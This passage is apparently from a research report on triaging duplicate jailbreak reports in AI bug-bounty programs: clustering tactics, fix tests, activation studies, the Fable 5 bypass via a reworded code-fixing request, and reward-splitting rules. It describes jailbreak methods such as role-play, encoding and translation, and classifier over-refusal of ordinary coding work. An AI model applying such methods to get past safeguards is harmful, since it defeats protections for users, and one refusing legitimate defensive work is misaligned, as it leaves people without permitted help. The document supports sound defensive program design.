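Researchers have tried to group attacks by method for other reasons, mainly to find gaps in safety training and testing. An early example, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), started with 16,854 prompts from real chatbot conversations that automated filters had flagged as likely jailbreaks. The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 tactics. OpenAI's GPT-4 then separated the core request in each prompt from the tactics around it and defined every new tactic.

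This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. The researchers sorted the tactics into 5,688 groups by comparing embeddings of their definitions, with a threshold of 0.75. They didn't compare the tactics' names, because GPT-4 could give the same tactic very different names.

A bounty program that treated each WildTeaming group as a separate technique would recognise more than 100 times as many techniques as the Sapienza taxonomy, which has 50. Neither count is wrong in itself, because how finely a researcher should divide methods depends on the purpose. Software that uses a threshold still leaves that decision to whoever sets the threshold.

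*WildTeaming at Scale* also compared automated tools for producing jailbreaks, and its results show how much the unit matters. AutoDAN repeatedly alters jailbreaks written by people, while PAIR uses a language model to write and revise its attempts. These are the results against Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

| Tool | Average similarity of successful prompts | Groups of tactics found |
|---|---|---|
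| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 36 |
| PAIR | 0.530 | 27 |

AutoDAN's prompts are nearly all the same jailbreak when compared by text, while PAIR's are quite varied. But AutoDAN's prompts are more varied than PAIR's when compared by tactics. This is probably because AutoDAN starts from long prompts that each combine many tactics, and it keeps those tactics while changing little of the rest. A bounty program would count very few findings from AutoDAN if it compared whole prompts, but might count dozens if it paid for every tactic.

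Damianakis and Psounis tested more directly whether software can find groups that match human categories. They excluded attacks that only target a model's safety training, so most jailbreaks would fall outside their data. However, jailbreaks share many methods with the attacks they studied, including role-play and encoding.

Damianakis and Psounis removed the requested content from 4,663 attacks and used three versions of an embedding process to sort them into 33 groups, to match the number of techniques the attacks used. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had labelled the techniques, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 300 records from the wider collection. The software didn't use the labels to form the groups.

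A score of 0 means the groups matched the labels no better than chance, and 1 means they matched perfectly. A general-purpose embedding model scored 0.36, which rose to 0.51 when it was instructed to represent how each attack was constructed. A different model without that instruction scored 0.26.

This suggests that removing the requested content helps but is not enough. All three versions worked on text without it, yet their groups still reflected topic and vocabulary as well as method. The instruction helped considerably, and a bounty program could easily copy it.

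The software did worse when attacks came from different collections, because it had largely learned to recognise each collection's style. Within a collection, it put 98% of pairs with identical technique labels in the same group, but also 39% of pairs with different labels. Across collections, it grouped only 0.3% of pairs with identical labels together, compared with 15% of random pairs.

Bounty reports resemble the second case because many people write them, each in their own way. If two researchers discover the same method independently, their prompts may have little else in common. Software like this would be better at catching one person who submits five rewordings than at recognising that two strangers have found the same method.

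Software also has difficulty determining how many groups there are. The researchers tried a method that chooses the number itself, and it found between two and sixteen groups, depending on the embedding. In two of the three cases, it treated at least 70% of the attacks as noise and left them ungrouped. A program that paid one reward per group could hardly accept this, because its total bill would depend on the embedding, a technical setting that no researcher had agreed to.

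Combinations add to the problem. The attacks used only 33 techniques, but in 631 different sets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) avoids this by requiring its taxonomy to classify attacks by fixed rules, according to the mechanism that gets them past a model's controls. It divides these mechanisms into eight categories and then into narrower types. Fixed rules would make duplicate decisions more predictable, but if each combined attack gets only one label, an analyst may lose the information needed to see what is new about it.

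### Counting partial overlap

The methods described so far lead to a yes or no for each pair. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures partial overlap between the building blocks of two jailbreaks. It defines their similarity as the number of blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either. If A uses only a fictional frame, and D uses that frame and an encoding, they share one of two blocks, so their similarity is 0.5.

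It then calculates an effective number of jailbreaks. If all *n* jailbreaks have equal weight, this is *n*² divided by the sum of every entry in the table of similarities. Each jailbreak has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the sum for A and D is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the effective number is 4/3, or about 1.33. For two jailbreaks, the effective number ranges from 1 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common.

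This seems a fairer description of A and D than calling them one finding or two, and a program could use it to pay D part of a reward. But the calculation above leaves out a step. *AI Security Leaderboard* first ignores any block that every jailbreak in the pool contains. If the pool consists only of A, C and D, the fictional frame is ignored, the three have nothing else in common, and they count as 3. If G, which doesn't use the frame, is added to the pool, the frame counts again and the four jailbreaks together count as only 2.4.

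Adding an unrelated report would therefore reduce the total. Ignoring common blocks may make sense in a benchmark, where the pool is fixed and shared features don't help distinguish attacks. In a bounty program, it would make one person's reward depend on what strangers submitted. A program using this method should keep the common blocks. It would also need to identify the blocks correctly, which GPT-5 did poorly in the Sapienza experiment.

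### Have researchers tested any of this on real bounty decisions?

Neither *WildTeaming at Scale* nor Damianakis and Psounis compared their groups with a bounty program's decisions. The nearest test is 0DIN's, because its 55 pairs came from real vulnerability reports and people labelled them. But 0DIN doesn't say whether those labels were the decisions that determined payment or were made later for the test. It also doesn't report how often two people agreed on a label.

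0DIN, Anthropic and OpenAI could run a better test on their own records by hiding the outcome of each past report, having the software choose the closest earlier report, and comparing its choice with the analyst's decision. They should report results separately for paraphrases, translations, encodings and changes of subject, because an overall figure could mask a complete failure on any one of them.

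Even a perfect score would show only that the software agreed with the analysts. If they had wrongly treated all role-play jailbreaks as one finding, the software would repeat their mistake. To find out whether the analysts were right, a bounty program would need evidence from the model itself, such as whether a fix for one jailbreak also stops the other.

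## Can testing a fix show whether two jailbreaks are the same?

A program can get evidence about whether two jailbreaks are the same by building a trial fix for one and testing on the model whether it also stops the other.

### Running the test

Take reports A and B from the earlier example. B's author paraphrased A, but the analyst doesn't know that. Report G, which gets the same content as A by a different method, can serve as the unrelated jailbreak. The program could proceed as follows:

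1. Generate many variants of A that apply its method to a range of forbidden subjects, and set some of them aside.
2. Measure how often the current system lets through the set-aside variants, B and G, and how often it refuses harmless requests.
3. Train a safety classifier on the remaining variants of A and on other harmless requests, without showing it B or G.
4. Measure everything again with the new classifier in place.

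The figures below are invented. They show two ways the test could turn out.

| | Before | After a narrow repair | After an over-broad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside variants of A that succeed | 62% | 2% | 2% |
| Attempts with B that succeed | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Attempts with G that succeed | 58% | 55% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 3% | 15% |

The narrow repair removes 92% of B's successes and only 5% of G's, which is good evidence that B depends on the same method as A. G asks for the same content and is barely affected, so the classifier can't simply have learned to block the subject. The over-broad repair has the same effect on B, but it stops G almost as well and refuses many more harmless requests, so its effect on B is little evidence that B and A share a method.

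The program can combine the two falls in one number, where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair:

specific effect = (B₀ − B₁)/B₀ − (G₀ − G₁)/G₀

This gives 0.86 for the narrow repair and 0.02 for the over-broad one. With 100 attempts per measurement, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so G's fall from 58% to 55% could easily be chance, while B's fall is much larger than chance would plausibly produce.

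The set-aside variants of A test whether the repair worked. If they still succeed, the repair has failed, and B still working doesn't show that B is new. Choosing G is more awkward because the analyst has to judge before the test that it is unrelated to A, which is the kind of judgement the test is supposed to replace. Using several control jailbreaks with very different methods reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

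### How far does one repair reach?

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how well a defence can block a whole class of jailbreaks after its developer has seen only a few. They prepared a variant of each of six known attack strategies that the defence would not see in training. Some variants added translation, misspelling or an encoding, much like C and D in the earlier example. For each strategy, a language model then imitated the observed jailbreak to write 1,000 new ones aimed at other forbidden requests, a step the researchers call proliferation.

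They tried five defences on three language models. The best one trained a safety classifier on the imitations. After seeing one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%. A 93.6% reduction would lower a variant's success rate from 60% to about 4%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

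These results suggest that a fix for one jailbreak often stops translated and re-encoded versions of it too. But the classifier was trained on an example of every strategy, so the headline figures don't show whether a fix for one strategy would stop another. To use this method to identify duplicates, a bounty program would have to train the classifier on one report at a time.

The result also depended on how much effort went into the repair. With the best defence, attacks succeeded an average of 12% of the time across familiar attacks and unseen variants when no imitations were used, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set. Another defence used regular expressions (rules that match patterns of characters). It worked well on the kinds of attack it had seen but lost much more of its effect on unseen variants. If a developer repaired A with such a rule, B would be more likely to still work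 and count as new, even though neither report had changed.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 plain harmful requests and three rewritten versions of each. It generalised poorly, blocking 72% of the plain requests but only 50% of those placed in a template, 20% of those in computer code and 12% of those in Base64. A developer using this classifier might well find that D needed its own repair. Yang and colleagues then built a smaller classifier that keeps learning after release. It needed a median of 2 training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, with a range of 2 to 38.

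Other defences work against a much wider range of jailbreaks. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on two or three jailbreak methods chosen from five. The defence cut the success rate of familiar methods to below 5% and of four unfamiliar ones to below 10%, though how well it transferred depended on the training methods chosen. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) taught a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. Training on 500 examples was enough for strong resistance, and including more types of jailbreak improved resistance to methods outside the training set.

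A defence that generalises well is good for safety but makes the fix test less informative, because it can make unrelated jailbreaks look like duplicates. The clearest case is *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which trained the same defence separately on three kinds of harmful example and then on all three together.

| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
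|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Computer-generated jailbreak strings | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The version in the top row was trained without any jailbreaks, yet it rejected about as many attacks as the version trained on everything. Taken literally, the fix test would make almost every jailbreak a duplicate of a plain harmful request, and the program would owe no bounties. This defence presumably recognises the harmful request whatever surrounds it, which is useful but doesn't show whether two jailbreaks use the same method.

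The choice of harmless requests also matters. In the table, the defence passed at least 97% of ordinary harmless requests but had an over-refusal rate above 10%, which presumably comes from harmless prompts that look suspicious. A program that tested only everyday questions could miss this over-refusal. For report A, the harmless set should include ordinary fiction about crime.

Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT against one kind of bad behaviour at a time and tested it on the others. Training against frustrated responses raised the jailbreak success rate from 0.49 to 0.87. Training only on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 1.00 to 0.42. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are clearly different problems, so a fall in one problem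 after training on another doesn't prove that the two are the same.

### Order and timing

The answer can also depend on which jailbreak the program repairs. D puts A's fictional frame into an encoding. Suppose the classifier can read the encoding and the program runs the test in both directions, with these invented results:

| Classifier trained on | Attempts with A that succeed | Attempts with D that succeed |
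|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 60% |
| Variants of A | 2% | 8% |
| Variants of D | 57% | 3% |

When the classifier trains on A, it learns to recognise the fictional frame and therefore stops D as well. When it trains on D, it can learn to block anything in D's encoding instead, which doesn't stop A. D is therefore a duplicate if A was reported first, but A is a new finding if D was reported first. The program only needs to run the fix test in one direction, but running it in both shows the analyst how the reports differ.

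A developer can discourage the shortcut by including harmless requests in the same encoding. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When Sangfor's staff find a new jailbreak technique, they describe it and collect at least 30 examples. The system works out the rewriting rules behind the examples and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier learns that the form alone isn't dangerous. The harmful requests cover ten categories, which makes the classifier less likely to learn one subject instead of the technique. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples.

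Ming and colleagues' work also bears on the biggest practical obstacle, which is that triage usually happens before anyone has built a fix. Sangfor's manual process took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort, and in two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

A program could use the same approach to build a trial classifier purely for triage. Spending a day on this would rarely be worthwhile for a $500 report, but it would be for a $50,000 prize. The program could train one classifier on each original report and run every later submission through it, instead of training a new one for each pair of reports. Most reports would contain fewer than 30 examples, so the program would have to generate the rest, as Peng and colleagues did.

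The trial classifier may still generalise differently from the repair the developer eventually deploys. If the program closes B as a duplicate because the trial classifier stopped it, but the real repair doesn't stop it, that decision was wrong under the original fix test. The program could reduce this risk by using the same type of classifier for both, and it should retest B when the real repair is ready.

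### Do different jailbreaks act on the same part of the model?

The program might not need to test a fix if an analyst could see that two jailbreaks change the same process inside a model. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model's developer can record and compare.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied four open models to see whether different jailbreaks work through a shared process. For each type of jailbreak, they compared a model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They took the average difference as a "jailbreak vector" and subtracted it from the model's activations while the model answered other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

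Most vectors stopped nearly all of these jailbreaks, including types that looked nothing like the one the vector came from. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size, as a control, left success rates of 57% to 71%. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks may work through a similar internal mechanism.

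Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They took their results as evidence that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. On familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% for three of the five models. But when they left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on it, accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. A model from the developer Mistral was an exception.

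Both findings could be true because the experiments measure different things. Every jailbreak must stop the model from refusing. If subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes the model back towards refusal, it could block many jailbreaks even if each prevented refusal in a different way. Ball and colleagues note that their result is consistent with other research in which changing a single direction in the activations was enough to control refusal.

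A mechanism shared by nearly all jailbreaks is too general for a bounty program to use, because it would make them all duplicates, much as the defence in *AttentionSwitch* would. The differences that Kirch and colleagues found are more relevant, but a probe that fails on an unfamiliar method doesn't show where one finding ends and another begins. Both studies also used small open models that are now old.

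Ball and colleagues also found that jailbreaks of the same type formed clusters when they plotted the changes in activations, which looks more useful for identifying duplicates. Even computer-generated strings, which have no readable meaning and differ from one prompt to the next, clustered together. Activations might therefore help a developer match reports that share no recognisable wording. The developer wouldn't have to build a fix first, but outside platforms such as HackerOne usually couldn't make the comparison because they can't see inside the model. The developer would also need a method that separates one type of jailbreak from another. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that internal representations clearly separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but that is an easier distinction.

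### Fable 5 and the 99% figure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, the US government restricted the model over a reworded request. It placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but fixed it when the researchers asked. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

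Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak, writing that it "is not a guardrail bypass" because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She calls the behaviour "the model working as intended" in a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the restrictions.

Anthropic described the technique as a minor bypass. It acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but noted that outsiders knew little about the details.

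The request to fix the code was a reworded version of the request to review it. The model had refused the review request, so the reworded one, if it was a jailbreak at all, was the original and not a duplicate.

The dispute also shows that the fix test assumes everyone agrees on which requests are harmless. Moussouris would count a request to fix vulnerable code as harmless, so by her standard a classifier that blocked it would fail the harmless-request control. Anthropic could take the same block as evidence that the repair worked.

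Anthropic restored access on July 1 with an improved classifier, which it said stops "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" more than 99% of the time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the figure to Anthropic and gives no independent measurement. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but it didn't publish their results.

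Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what counted as a case. The figure could mean several things, depending on what the company tested.

| What Anthropic may have tested | What a 99% block rate would show |
|---|---|
| The prompts in the report, repeated many times | The classifier recognises those prompts |
| The same request with other pieces of code | The repair covers new targets |
| Paraphrases and translations of the request | The repair covers variants like B and C |
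| Any request that makes the model find vulnerabilities | The repair covers the whole effect |

The words "specific technique" suggest one of the narrower readings. But Anthropic also said that the classifier "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report", which could include other ways of getting the same result. Anthropic probably tested more than the exact prompts, since a fix that blocked only those would be easy to get around, but this isn't clear from the announcement.

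Even a large and varied test set may miss variants that someone writes in response to the fix. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences against automated attackers that revise their prompts after each failure. One defence had cut a fixed attack's success rate almost to zero, but it still failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted. The defences were not Anthropic's classifiers, so the result doesn't predict how Fable 5 would perform, but it does show that a defence can block 99% of attempts that use a fixed technique and still often fail against adapted variants.

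The evidence on harmless requests is also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more of them during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these tasks are "the daily work of defense", but neither says how often harmless requests are flagged. The safeguards were already broad before the update. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the original Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

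Suppose another researcher had found a different way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities, and the new classifier blocked that too. This would be weak evidence of a duplicate, because the classifier also blocks ordinary coding requests unrelated to the Amazon report. Anthropic could strengthen this evidence by publishing the success rates of the Amazon technique, an unrelated jailbreak and a set of ordinary coding requests before and after the update.

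### When a repaired jailbreak works again

If a fixed flaw seems to have returned, HackerOne treats the new report as a possible regression, not a duplicate. It advises the program to investigate whether the original fix was incomplete, a later change brought the flaw back, or the report describes a separate instance.

A single successful jailbreak after a fix can't show whether the fix was incomplete from the start or the old problem has returned. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries the old prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even if nothing has changed since the fix. A program should therefore record the success rate just after each fix and compare later reports with it. A rise from 1% to 40% would show that something has changed.

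The cause could be a new model, further training or a less strict classifier. Anthropic plans to refine Fable 5's new classifier so that it flags fewer harmless requests, and any such change could let the old technique through again. Someone who reported this might be telling Anthropic something new, even though the prompt was months old. Closing the report as a duplicate would discourage people from checking whether fixes last.

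Other variants still work after a fix because the fix never covered them, and Bugcrowd counts such gaps as new findings. Suppose a classifier update stops A and B, but C, which uses translation, still works half the time. If someone reports C after the update, the program should pay for it.

The case is harder when a report of C arrived before the update and the program closed it as a duplicate because it expected the fix for A to cover both. The update has shown that C needs a separate fix, so the program should reopen the report and pay for it. Otherwise the person who submitted it gets nothing, while someone else who submits the same translation a week later gets the reward.

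## Who is paid when several people report the same jailbreak?

When a program decides that several reports describe the same jailbreak, the first-reporter rule gives the whole reward to whoever submitted the earliest valid report. OpenAI's biology bounty worked this way until July 2026, paying the full reward for the first universal jailbreak.

### What does being first reward?

The rule rewards quick reporting rather than quick discovery. Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak on the same morning. One submits a rough report at noon. The other spends the afternoon measuring how often the jailbreak works and submits a much better report at six. The program pays the first researcher the full bounty, although its engineers will probably work from the second report.

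Google advises researchers to report every bug as early as possible, even before they can exploit it, and to add the remaining details later. This is sensible under this rule, because Google has seen duplicates arrive days, hours, minutes and, in one case, seconds after the original.

When two reports arrive a month apart, the first gives the developer an extra month to work on the repair. A lead of only an hour makes almost no difference to the repair, and the reward may depend on the researchers' schedules that day.

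Mozilla faced this problem with Firefox because it encourages people to fuzz the browser's nightly builds, which means feeding each new version automatically generated inputs until something breaks. Everyone gets the same build at about the same time, so two people can easily find the same bug within hours. Mozilla's *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) called the "first reporter wins" policy very frustrating for these researchers and replaced it with one under which everyone who reported a bug within 72 hours of the first report would share the bounty.

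Jailbreak researchers are in a similar position when a company releases a model, because many try similar methods on it in the first few days. Suppose two people each find the same jailbreak at a random moment in the 30 days after a release. The chance that they find it within *w* days of each other is 1 − (1 − *w*/30)², which is about 13% for two days, 19% for three and 41% for seven. Real discoveries probably cluster soon after the release, which would make these chances higher.

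Mozilla's window was still 72 hours in April 2024, but its *Security Bug Bounty Program* now sets it at 48. In *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), Mozilla reported a recent increase in duplicates and said that some researchers had managed to race its internal tools. It therefore reserves seven days for its automated methods to find the same bug, so an outsider can report first and still lose the reward. An AI developer that adopted this rule could exclude many jailbreaks from rewards, because software can generate thousands of variants in a week.

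Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* also makes exceptions when engineers can't act on the first report without information from someone else. The same rule would suit jailbreaks well. If nobody can get the prompt in the first report to work, and a later report contains a reliable version, an AI bounty program could pay the later researcher.

A similar question could arise in OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes most jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues if the report includes a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain who would earn that amount if one person reported the problem and another supplied the mitigation a day later.

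### 0DIN's two rules for sharing

Under 0DIN's terms of October 2, 2026, researchers who report the same jailbreak within seven days of the first report share the bounty if its severity is Medium or higher. For a Low-severity jailbreak, the first researcher to report it receives 100% of the bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%. Anyone after that shares the credit but gets no money.

At the maximum rates of $2,500 for Medium and $500 for Low, reports of equal quality would earn these amounts:

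| Reports | Medium, each | Medium, total | Low, in order of arrival | Low, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $500 | $500 |
| 2 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $500, $250 | $750 |
| 3 | $833 | $2,500 | $500, $250, $100 | $850 |
| 6 | $417 | $2,500 | $500, $250, $100, then credit only | $850 |

The first person to report a Low jailbreak keeps $500 no matter how many others report it, but the first person to report a Medium one can earn less as more reports come in. With six reports in a week, that person would earn less than $500.

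Many jailbreaks will earn less than these maximums. A June 2026 version of 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed guardrail jailbreaks at $500 to $1,000. If 0DIN valued a Medium jailbreak at $1,000, two reporters splitting the reward equally would get $500 each.

0DIN is a Mozilla program, and its rule for Medium jailbreaks closely follows Mozilla's wording for Firefox, but with a window of seven days instead of 48 hours. The longer window should cause little delay, because 0DIN allows itself two weeks to validate a report and would seldom be ready to pay within seven days.

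Mozilla and 0DIN also use the same adjustment for unequal quality. They split the bounty "at the level of the lesser report", then give the better report a prorated addition. Suppose 0DIN would have paid $2,500 for the better report alone and $1,500 for the weaker one. Splitting $1,500 gives each researcher $750. 0DIN doesn't publish a formula for the addition, but there are two obvious ways to calculate it:

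- 0DIN could add half of the $1,000 difference in value. The better report would then earn $1,250, exactly half of what it would have earned alone, and 0DIN would pay $2,000 in total.
- 0DIN could add the whole difference. The better report would earn $1,750, and the total would stay at $2,500.

Adding the whole difference seems fairer, although the word "prorated" fits the smaller addition better. With the smaller addition, a poor duplicate would save 0DIN $500 and cost the better researcher $1,250, which is hard to justify when the poor report may have added nothing.

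### Gaps in 0DIN's terms

0DIN doesn't say what happens to a Medium duplicate that arrives on the eighth day. Because 0DIN pays only for original findings, the researcher probably gets nothing. If so, submitting a duplicate a few minutes later can reduce the payment by $1,250.

The rule for Low jailbreaks has no seven-day limit, so a second report could apparently earn $250 even a month later, when a more serious duplicate would earn nothing. The reward is available only if nobody has disclosed the jailbreak to the public or the vendor. But 0DIN itself tries to notify the vendor after it reaches an agreement with the first researcher. If that notice counts as disclosure, the second and third rewards end on a date that later researchers cannot know.

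It is also unclear when a report counts as submitted. 0DIN recommends that researchers begin with a short abstract, and replies within three business days on whether the finding is in scope and what it might be worth. Suppose one researcher sends an abstract on Monday and the full report on Friday, while another sends a full report of the same jailbreak on Wednesday. 0DIN uses its "internal database clock" to determine eligibility, but doesn't explain which of the first researcher's two submissions counts. This determines who gets $500 and who gets $250 for a Low jailbreak, but hardly matters for a Medium one, because both researchers share the bounty either way.

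Severity can matter more than timing. When three people report a jailbreak in the same week, the third gets $100 if 0DIN rates the jailbreak Low and $833 if it rates it Medium. A later report may lead to the higher rating, for example by showing that the jailbreak works on several more vendors' models. 0DIN could judge that report better and use the quality adjustment to reward the extra testing. This would partly solve the earlier problem of A, E and F, where three people each demonstrate part of a jailbreak's reach, but only if all three reports arrived within the window.

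### How friends can exploit a shared reward

Sharing the reward is better for honest researchers than paying only the first reporter, but it also gives people a reason to recruit friends to submit the same jailbreak, a temptation CERT/CC described.

If nobody else has found a Medium jailbreak, a researcher gains nothing by getting a friend to report it too, because the two would split the $2,500 the researcher would have earned alone. But if an honest stranger has also reported it, the friend's report cuts the stranger's share from $1,250 to $833 and raises the amount the researcher and friend can split from $1,250 to $1,667. If the researcher recruited eight friends, the group would get $2,250 and the stranger $250.

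The rule for Low jailbreaks is easier to exploit because the friends gain even if nobody else reports the jailbreak. Three friends who report the same one collect $850 instead of $500, and 0DIN pays the extra $350. That is a small sum for one jailbreak, but they would earn 70% more on each if they pooled all their Low findings. This could also hurt an honest researcher who reports the jailbreak after them, since that researcher would get only credit instead of the $250 due to a second reporter.

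Competitions for finding flaws in blockchain software have used a formula to try to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person creates extra accounts to pose as several people. One organiser, Code4rena, explains in *Awarding* that researchers earn shares of a common prize pool for each flaw. If *n* people report the same flaw, each gets 0.85ⁿ⁻¹/*n* of the shares that a lone finder would have received. The total shares for a flaw therefore fall as the number of reports rises. If nobody else has found the flaw, a person who reports it from two accounts gets 15% fewer shares than they would from one.

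HackenProof, a bug bounty platform for blockchain projects, uses the same formula with 0.9 in place of 0.85. It tells users that reporting an issue from several accounts "does not result in more money".

*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) shows with a simple example that a person can gain by reporting the same issue twice, but only if someone else has also found it. Under the 0.9 formula, a serious flaw is worth 10 points to a lone finder and 4.5 points each to two finders. A third report lowers this to 2.7 points each. If two of the three reports come from one person, that person gets 5.4 points, 20% more than the 4.5 for reporting once.

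A program can remove this gain by halving the payment per report each time another report arrives. Let *p*(*n*) be the payment per report when there are *n* reports, and suppose *m* strangers have reported the jailbreak. A researcher earns *p*(*m* + 1) by reporting alone, and the researcher and a friend earn a total of 2 × *p*(*m* + 2) if both report. To ensure that adding the friend never raises the total, *p*(*m* + 2) must be at most half of *p*(*m* + 1) for every *m*, so exact halving is the smallest reduction that works.

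The table compares the four rules for a jailbreak that would earn a lone finder $1,000. In the last three columns, an honest stranger has already reported the jailbreak.

| Rule | Two friends, no stranger | Researcher alone, with stranger | Two friends, with stranger | Stranger's reward after the friend joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $1,000 | $500 | $667 | Falls from $500 to $333 |
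| Code4rena's formula | $850 | $425 | $482 | Falls from $425 to $241 |
| Halving | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | Falls from $500 to $250 |
| 100%, 50%, 20% | $1,500 | $500 | $700 | Stays at $1,000 |

Halving stops the friends from gaining but takes more from the stranger than an equal split does. It is also harsh when many people find the same jailbreak honestly. If five people reported it independently, each would get $62.50, and the program would pay $312.50 in total instead of the $1,000 it would pay a single finder. Code4rena's formula has a similar effect. In one of its examples, a lone finder earns about $4,799 for a serious flaw, while 19 people who report another serious flaw share about $201.

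Code4rena may accept that result because it wants researchers to look for flaws that others will miss. A jailbreak program has less reason to accept it, because if 19 people find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too. The program shouldn't want researchers to ignore that jailbreak just because they expect to earn $10.

Drastic Watermelon says that colluders' biggest problem by far is not knowing whether a stranger has found the same flaw, because a wrong guess costs them money under a shrinking reward. They would lose nothing by guessing wrong under 0DIN's equal split, since two friends with no rival still share the full $2,500.

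Some competitions judge reports while submissions are still open, so a participant who learns that a finding has duplicates can submit more reports of it before the deadline. 0DIN could create the same problem if it told a researcher on the third day that somebody else had reported the jailbreak, because the researcher would have four days to recruit a friend to report it too. It could avoid this by telling nobody about duplicates until the seven days had passed, which would fit within its two weeks for validation.

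0DIN also requires a government-issued photo ID before it pays, so one person would struggle to collect under several names, but the ID check doesn't stop friends from each reporting the same jailbreak under their own name. Researchers must also keep the details of a submission confidential during validation. This rule should prohibit telling a friend about a jailbreak after reporting it, but it is less clear whether it covers telling the friend beforehand.

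An equal split with these precautions seems better for Medium jailbreaks than a formula that cuts everyone's reward. The Low scale is harder to defend. 0DIN could keep the scale's proportions but make the three payments add up to $500, so three reports would earn $294, $147 and $59. Friends could no longer raise the total by submitting duplicates, but the first researcher would earn less whenever a duplicate arrived and might have to wait longer for the final amount.

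### Credit for later reporters

A program that can't afford to pay later reporters can still recognise their work. When a program on HackerOne closes a report as a duplicate, it can add each later reporter to the original report as an external participant, who can read the report and comment on it. These researchers could help with the fix by testing whether their own variants still work.

Showing the second researcher the earlier report carries a particular risk for jailbreaks. If the program has mistaken two different jailbreaks for duplicates, it gives the researcher another one that works. With an ordinary duplicate, the researcher learns little new.

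Public credit is separate from joining a private discussion. 0DIN names researchers in its final advisory if they wish, and later reporters of a Low jailbreak share that credit. 0DIN doesn't say whether someone who reports a Medium one after seven days gets any. The advisory may also take a long time to appear, because 0DIN publishes a model vulnerability only after it decides that the jailbreak no longer materially affects mainstream models. If nobody fixes a jailbreak, everyone who reported it could go without public credit.

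Credit can still have some financial value. 0DIN may offer extra tools and opportunities to researchers with a good record, so a friend who adds a fourth report of a Low jailbreak might benefit without being paid. But sharing credit is much less likely to encourage collusion than sharing cash, and it takes less away from the first researcher.

OpenAI's condition for credit is stricter. In the November 2025 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promises to credit the first researcher to report a unique vulnerability that "leads to a code or configuration change". Fortune (2023) quoted the same condition when the program opened that April. OpenAI doesn't promise credit to later reporters, or to a first reporter whose finding it accepts but doesn't act on.

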